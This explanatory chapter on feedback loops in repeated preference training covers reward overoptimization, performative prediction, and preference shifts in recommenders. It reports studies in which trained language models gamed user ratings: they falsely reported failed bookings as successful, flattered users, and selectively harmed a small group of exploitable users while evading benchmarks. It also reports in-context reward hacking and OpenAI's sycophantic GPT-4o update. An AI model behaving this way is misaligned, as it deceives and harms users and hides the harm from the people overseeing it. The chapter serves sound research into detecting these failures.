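The usual reason to collect more preference data and retrain is reward overoptimization. The reward model learns from an early policy's responses, but as training changes the policy, it produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Training then favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the learned score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Retraining the reward model on judgements of the new responses can correct these errors, but further policy training may expose others.

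Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed this process over four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing such methods. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, in place of human annotators. A new reward model was trained on these labels, and PPO then trained the policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps. The gold model also scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

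| Choice in each round | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds pooled, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | Pooling did best; the sample was slightly ahead of the latest round only |
| Reward model | The latest, the mean or minimum score of all models so far, or an average of their weights | The latest did about as well as the mean or the averaged weights |
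| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model, a blend with the latest policy, or the latest policy | The original model was the most reliable |

Wolf and colleagues plot the gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from the original model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed as divergence grew and was negative beyond about 200. After four rounds, every method of combining data kept it positive even at high divergence, and pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with every round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration. The distributions of learned and gold scores also moved apart again at high divergence, which a comparison of average scores can miss.

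Pooling gave the last reward model four times as much data as training on the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier findings that more data reduces overoptimization, and the small lead of the equal-sized sample suggests that quantity explains most of the benefit. Older data may also help because it includes kinds of responses the policy no longer produces. If the railway assistant has drifted into ten-paragraph answers, a reward model trained only on those answers can't learn that two paragraphs are better.

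When each round continued training from the latest policy, the policy had trouble recovering from early damage. With sampled data, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, whereas the same data gave steady improvement when each round restarted from the original model. Blending the two policies improved the average over the rounds, but the most damaged runs did not recover. Blending was more competitive with larger reward models of 160 million parameters. At that size, taking the mean or minimum of several reward models also gave results close to those of pooling.

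The prompts came from the same fixed collection, each exchange had a single turn, and the judge never changed, so only the responses depended on the policy. The experiment shows that retraining can correct a reward model's errors on new responses to familiar prompts, but it did not test what happens when the policy changes the prompts or the course of a conversation.

### When a small change in reward moves the policy far

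Wolf and colleagues describe their loop as performative prediction, with the reward model as the deployed model. Here $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses after PPO has trained a policy on the reward model with parameters $\theta$. A reward model would be stable if it stayed the same after the team optimized a policy against it, collected new labels and retrained it.

They argue that the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy, and therefore the data. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and retraining changes their reward difference from +0.01 to −0.01. The optimal policy gives the first answer probability $\sigma(\text{difference}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, that probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. With $\beta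 = 0.0001$, the value in the experiment, it falls from almost 100% to almost zero. PPO normally stops well short of this optimum, so a real policy would change less. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't usually have.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a more general proof that optimal policies can change abruptly as the reward changes when several actions are almost equally good. Entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, makes the change gradual, but the policy earns less reward.

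When the data change abruptly in response to predictions, there may be no single stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. But a mixture of models can still be stable. If half the deployments predict 0.5 and half predict 0.499, the outcomes are an even mix of 0 and 1, and no single prediction does noticeably better on that mix. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find such mixtures without assuming that the data respond smoothly, and with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method.

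#### Updating the reference policy

The reference policy can also feed back into later rounds. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the probability of winning a comparison directly. In the notation used here, its optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{P(y \,\succ\, \text{sample})/\beta},$$

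where the exponent contains the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling policy.

Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference initially gives both answers equal probability. Training raises the log-odds of A by 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. If the reference stays fixed, the probability stays at 73% in further rounds. If each new policy becomes the next reference, the log-odds rise by 1 every round. After five rounds, A has a probability of 99.3%, so the answers have almost no variety even though the judges' preference for A is modest.

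Chen and colleagues prove that strongly ordered preferences can cause this kind of collapse when updates are aggressive and the samples come mostly from the current policy. Under the same conditions, cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings that guarantee convergence. Xiong and colleagues' mathematics models did better when the reference model was updated each round, but they ran only three rounds and could check the answers.

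### Fresh data and selected outputs

Some companies also fine-tune a model to imitate the responses that users chose. In a simple version, users see two samples from the current model, and when one is answer A and the other is answer B, they choose A with probability 0.6. If A starts as 50% of the model's answers, training on the chosen answers raises its share to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. If half of every round's data instead comes from a fixed set with equal numbers of A and B, the share of A settles at 55%.

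Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove similar results in a model where users' preferences also drift towards what they see. Without outside data, any output with a large enough initial lead can take over completely. With enough reference data, the system converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. This guarantee is very conservative. When $\tau$, a measure of how sharply users choose between outputs, is 1, the proof's bound on how strongly selection reacts to the model is about 139, which ensures convergence only if model outputs make up less than about 0.7% of the data.

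Outside data may not always be necessary. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting outputs with several reward functions can preserve several kinds of high-reward output under certain conditions.

The requirements are much weaker if nobody selects among the outputs. Hardt considers a language model trained on a mixture of fresh text and its own unselected output. If 10% of each round's data is fresh, the gap between the model and the fresh text shrinks by 10% per round, so a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. Keeping all the old generated text makes the gap shrink much more slowly. If the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, 76% of the gap remains after 22 rounds.

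This is compatible with the benefit of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Their old data consisted of judgements, which remained correct because the judge did not change, whereas Hardt's consist of text for the model to imitate, including any errors earlier models made.

### When the environment responds to the policy

In a conversation, a policy can change the requests it receives, the rewards for its actions and the replies that follow them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both the reward function and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn a higher reward in the environment that results from deploying it. A stable policy may still not be optimal, because another policy could earn a higher reward once the environment has responded to that other policy.

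Their one-state example fits the railway assistant. Suppose the assistant either explains the refund rules or files a claim directly, and explains with probability $\theta$. Explaining has a reward of $0.5 - 0.2\,\theta$ and filing has a reward of $0.5 + 0.2\,\theta$, because passengers who have learned the rules bring better documents next time. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, filing looks better in the data because its reward includes a benefit that the explanations produced. Retraining therefore reduces the explanations until none are left and the average reward is 0.5. Explaining a quarter of the time would give an average of 0.525.

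Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if a penalty on the squared frequencies of states and actions is strong enough. The required strength grows quickly with the number of states and the length of the task. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for rewards and transitions, the penalty's coefficient must exceed about 2 million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. Conversations have vastly more than ten states, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable coefficient for a language model. Learning from samples also requires the deployed policy's data to cover what the next policy will do, the same requirement that limits evaluation from logs.

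Later papers relax parts of this framework. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result beyond environments with few enough states to list in a table. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its previous state, as it would if passengers needed several weeks to get used to a new assistant. Its method deploys the same policy several times before retraining. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks directly for the optimal policy rather than a stable one, which earlier retraining methods aim for.

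*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a February 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, explains why it is harder to confirm that a model is optimal than that it is stable. A team can check stability by deploying the model and retraining on the resulting data. To confirm optimality, the team would have to know how every alternative performs on the data that it would produce. The survey classifies problems by how much the team knows about $D(\theta)$. If the team can simulate the response, it can run many rounds without deploying anything, but for conversations this brings back the errors of user simulators. The basic theory also assumes no memory, so the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The survey treats settings with memory as a separate extension.

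### Decisions for each round

Teams should normally keep the judgements from every round and record which policy produced each response. The exceptions are judgements made under a standard that has since changed and labels that depended on how an old policy continued the conversation. The clarifying-question labels from earlier sections depend on an old policy in this way, so the team should rerun those branches with the current policy. Generated text needs stricter limits when the model is trained to imitate it. In that case, teams should include a steady share of fresh human text and give less weight to output from old models.

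Combining recent rounds can also stop retraining from overshooting. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that training on an equal mix of the last two rounds converges for a somewhat wider class of problems than training on the latest round alone. Suppose detailed answers reduce the need for detail, so the average of $z$ is $1 - 1.2\,\theta$. If the model is retrained on only the latest requests, $\theta$ swings ever more widely around the stable point, but it converges if the model is trained on the last two rounds together. If the feedback is positive and equally strong, $\theta$ diverges in both cases.

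When a learned reward model provides the score, it is safer to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model. This limits how far the policy can improve, but it also discards bad behavior learned in earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy, as REFUEL does in each round, makes more sense when the reward is reliable. The team should then stop each round before the true score begins to fall, because later rounds may not reverse the decline.

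To see whether a round has helped, the team needs a fixed set of opening requests that is never used in training, and judgements that don't come from the reward model. It should also test the policies from before and after the round on a sample of new requests. The table gives invented success rates for two versions of the railway assistant.

| Policy | Requests from before the update | Requests from after the update |
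|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 60% |
| New | 76% | 67% |

The success rate in daily use fell from 70% to 67% after the update, although the new policy is better than the old one on both the old and the new requests. The rate fell because the update attracted harder requests. To separate this effect from the quality of the policy, both policies must be compared on both sets of requests. Testing the old policy on the new requests requires a simulated user or a small live trial.

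Before retraining the reward model, the team can also test it on fresh judgements of the policy's latest responses. If it predicts them about as well as it predicts held-out judgements from the previous round, another round will probably add little. If its accuracy has dropped sharply, the policy is now producing responses that the reward model can't score reliably, and new labels are likely to be worth their cost.

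## When the policy changes the people who judge it

Testing two policies on the same requests shows which is better only if the judges keep the same standard, and people who use an assistant every week may come to expect different things from it. If railway passengers get used to confident answers, they may start to rate a clarifying question as a failure, and the next round of training will make such questions rarer. Researchers first studied this loop in recommender systems. The system chooses what to show, what people see changes what they like and click, and their clicks train the system.

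### How recommendations narrow

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a single user whose interest in item $a$ at time $t$ is $\mu_t(a)$. The user clicks on the item with probability $\sigma(\mu_t(a))$. In their simulations, each showing then changes the interest by a fixed step $\delta$:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click,} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

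The average change in interest per showing is $\delta\,(2\sigma(\mu) - 1)$. For a positive $\delta$, an interest of 0.5 leads to a click 62% of the time and grows by about $0.24\,\delta$. An interest of 2 grows by about $0.76\,\delta$, and an interest of −0.5 falls by about $0.24\,\delta$, so small initial differences widen.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item the system shows indefinitely will grow or fall without limit if, on average, strong interest keeps rising and strong dislike keeps deepening. The recommender only affects how fast this happens. In the simulations, systems with perfect knowledge of the user narrowed the selection fastest, so more accurate prediction sped up the narrowing. Algorithms that kept trying uncertain items were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. A steadily growing supply of new items can prevent interests from growing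 or falling without limit, because the system can then limit how often it shows each item. The theorem doesn't establish that real interests reinforce themselves.

People's behaviour can also narrow while their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. They measured the similarity of two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 20 items each and 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

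When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it retrained in every round, the similarity kept growing beyond what ideal recommendations would have produced, and users got no extra value from their choices. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. So if an assistant's users all start choosing the same kind of answer, it may be because they have seen fewer alternatives, rather than because their tastes have changed. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data, much like the propensity correction for missing ratings, could reduce the similarity and increase the value to users.

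### When changing users pays off

A system rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or make people more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a learning algorithm learns to do the second. In one test, an agent can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from its current reward should always defect, and the agent almost always did when trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

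The result changed when they added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and got copied. Many populations then learned to cooperate, although the reward and the basic learning rule had not changed.

In a simulated news service, the same selection step sped up improvements in prediction, but also changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, the selection step caused more of these changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

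Companies also select among language models. Even if training scores only single replies, choosing the version with the highest user satisfaction after a month could favour one that changes its users. Krueger and colleagues did not test language models, but their results show why a short horizon in the training loss may not be enough to prevent this.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict such changes before a recommender is released. They train a model of users on logged choices, then run the new recommender with these simulated users to see how their preferences would change. They also score the items users choose by the preferences those users started with and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They add both scores to the training objective, which penalizes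 a recommender whose content appeals only to users whose preferences it has changed.

The table gives total engagement in their simulation, measured by each standard.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
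| Long-term, with the added scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its content had almost no value when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding the other scores reversed this but lowered engagement by about 30%. The approach still worked when the recommender trained on the learned user model instead of the true simulated users. That model overrated the recommender trained without the other scores, but still ranked it below the one trained with them.

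The simulation was set up so that changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and the method needs an assumption about how choices reveal preferences. It also uses random recommendations to estimate how people would have changed without a recommender, and that estimate may be poor.

### Whose preferences should count?

In the 2024 paper with the example of Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should maximize if it can change the reward function itself. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's evaluative state $\theta$ changes along with the ordinary state:

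$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{with reward } R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \text{ for each } \theta.$$

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, so he values a showing at −100. One showing makes him a believer, who values each further showing at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 and there are three steps.

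| Preferences used | Formula | Show theories at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | −300 | 0 |
| Current at each step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | +300 | 0 |

Maximizing reward therefore requires opposite actions depending on whether Bob judges them before or after he is influenced. Measuring his preferences more accurately wouldn't help, because all the numbers are already known. Nor can we tell from the numbers which judgement is right. The same numbers could also describe someone who hates exercise at first and comes to love it, and many people would approve of the influence in that case.

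A longer horizon can give a system more reason to influence a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a process with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the person gives a higher average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it, a system that maximizes ratings made with the person's preferences at the time will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. For example, passengers might give the assistant an average of 0.7 per week with their present standards and 0.8 once they prefer confident answers. If the assistant loses 5 points in ratings while changing their standards, the extra 0.1 per week makes up the loss after 50 weeks.

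Short horizons also cause a problem, because a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later. The paper considers eight possible objectives and finds a fault in each.

| Objective | How it judges actions | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | It can reward making people easier to satisfy |
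| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | It ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even with a single step |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | It can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people to improve on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
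| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, with a ban on altering how they would naturally develop | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | It still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | By all the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

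Even a fixed standard can give a system reason to change someone's preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge an output after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Long training on a fixed reward model is closer to the initial-reward objective. Retraining the reward model on newer judgements may not help. If Bob is a believer when the team collects new labels, he will ask for more of the same, and the system can settle into a performatively stable state that the earlier Bob would have rejected.

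### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A policy can also learn which users already reward harmful answers, without changing anyone's preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on simulated ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels instead of pairs. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the highest- and lowest-rated conversations became its training data.

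In conversations with only one or two model turns, the simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action or answers to political questions. They sometimes rewarded answers that harmed them, for example because they couldn't see that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged harmful habits, reported failed bookings as successful and agreed with extreme political views. The Llama model had already been through safety training, and larger Gemma 2 models changed in similar ways.

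In the emotional-support setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable and gave the model background on each user. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to respond harmfully to them and appropriately to everyone else. This also happened when the background didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible.

Harm this concentrated is easy to miss. If it affects every conversation with that 2% and no others, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none of it. Standard benchmarks often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored the same as before training.

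The team tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round did little to reduce the harm in the emotional-support setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved benchmark scores, which could make the model seem safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more but had side effects. In the booking setting, it stopped the false reports of success, but the model began to discourage people from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to recognize.

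Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. The reasoning often justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to treat users differently even when it can't plan beyond a turn or two. But because language models produced all the ratings, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward harmful answers. Those models, like the agreeable simulators described earlier, had weaknesses the policy could learn to exploit.

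### The loop without retraining

Even when a model's weights stay fixed, its outputs can also change the world its later inputs come from. Suppose the railway assistant writes a weekly service notice and sees passengers' reactions before writing the next one. A confident forecast gets more approval than a cautious one, so the next notice is more confident. Passengers then plan tighter connections, and their complaints about missed trains become part of the assistant's context.

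Alexander Pan and co-authors called this in-context reward hacking in 2024. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly revised its social media posts to get more engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. Stopping preference training would not have prevented this, since the feedback reached the model through its context.

A test with a single reply will miss such a loop. A team can run the same frozen model through several cycles, once with the reactions in its context and once without. If the notices become more confident only when the reactions are included, the feedback is the likely cause. Testing how passengers respond to the notices still requires a simulation or a small live trial.

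### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". User ratings may not have been the only cause. The programmer Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's early assessment that changes to feedback, memory and data freshness had each looked beneficial but may together have increased sycophancy.

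OpenAI's offline tests didn't catch the problem. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because it did well in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. These tests were a weak check on the new reward, because immediate user approval could raise both the reward and the test results.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and plans to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people enjoy flattery at first and regret it later, as with clickbait. It wouldn't help in Alice's case, because she is still satisfied at the end.

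The incident confirms that user ratings can contribute to harmful behaviour in a widely used product. It doesn't show that the model changed its users' preferences. Many people may have liked flattering answers from the start, and the update was available for only a few days.

### Experiments with people

Field evidence suggests the effects on opinions are often small. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the ranking algorithm did. In 2025, Naijia Liu and co-authors published four experiments in *PNAS* in which nearly 9,000 people used a video platform built to resemble YouTube. Slanted recommendations had limited effects on their policy views. These experiments tested short-term exposure, so they can't rule out a slower effect over months of use. They also measured political attitudes rather than how people judge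 recommendations, which would matter for the next round of training.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot over a longer period. Their 3,160 participants first used it for four weeks without persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

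| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic. This low exposure doesn't fully explain the difference, since the estimated effect on people who received at least one argument about basic income because of the instruction was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views moved no further. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a conversation devoted to the topic.

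The comparison also favours the open conversation because the survey measured its effect immediately. In a separate test with the same participants, a conversation about social media had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert one.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that one hidden instruction achieved little, but it doesn't put a limit on what repeated preference training could do. They gave the chatbot an instruction but never trained it on users' reactions, so it could not learn which arguments worked. The chatbot also argued against people on one topic, whereas a policy trained on ratings is more likely to agree with them and can change its style in every conversation.

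Training on users' ratings would sometimes discourage a model from influencing them. Participants with the covert chatbot were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. But *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with the opposite result. People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. Training on these ratings would have favoured the misleading chatbot. Later corrections reversed its effect on beliefs, but ratings collected before the corrections would have stayed in the data.

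The small field effects don't reflect a lack of ability. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Velez and colleagues note that further training can make models more persuasive, citing *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models with 76,977 people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an overview of the research, finds no evidence that this ability has led to persuasion outside studies.

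None of these experiments trained an assistant on its users' ratings for months and then tested whether those users judged answers differently. We need that evidence to tell how strong the loop is in preference training.

### What to monitor

To find out whether users' standards are changing, a team has to keep the answers they judge constant. It can ask people to choose between the same stored pairs of answers, such as a confident reply and a clarifying question, before and after several months of use. A randomly chosen group should keep using the old assistant, because people's standards also change for other reasons. Suppose the share who prefer the confident reply rises from 50% to 60% among users of the new assistant and from 50% to 52% among the others. The new assistant then accounts for about 8 points of the 10-point rise. With one judgement per person at the end, the team needs about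 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Annotators who don't use the assistant should also judge a sample of its conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about an individual annotator, so it has less chance to exploit that person's particular weaknesses. Annotators can still share weaknesses with users, such as a preference for confident prose, so they need to see the facts of the case, which in the booking experiment would include the failed tool call.

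Some results only become visible later. The railway company could ask for a rating at the end of a conversation and check a month later whether the claim was correct. The table shows invented results for an old and a new assistant.

| Users | Rated helpful immediately | Correct claim a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent travellers (90%) | 80% → 85% | 71% → 72% |
| First-time claimants (10%) | 80% → 95% | 65% → 45% |
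| All | 80% → 86% | 70% → 69% |

The overall figures show happier passengers and almost the same number of correct claims. Only the split by group shows that first-time claimants are much worse off, even though they are the most satisfied. A delayed rating of satisfaction might have missed this too, because people who never learn that their claim was wrong have no reason to change their minds.

If the team doesn't know in advance which users are at risk, it can start with conversations that got high ratings but had poor outcomes, and look for what those users have in common. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, since general benchmarks may not trigger the behaviour. If the team samples users at random, it needs 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 2% of users, and far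 more to estimate how well the assistant serves that group.

Researchers outside the company can do some of this. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same prompts over time to detect when its answers become more political. To catch targeted behaviour, these prompts would also have to come from accounts with different histories and stated circumstances.

At least one of these measures should play no part in training or in choosing which version to release. Otherwise, selection can favour versions that raise the measure by changing the people who provide it, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.
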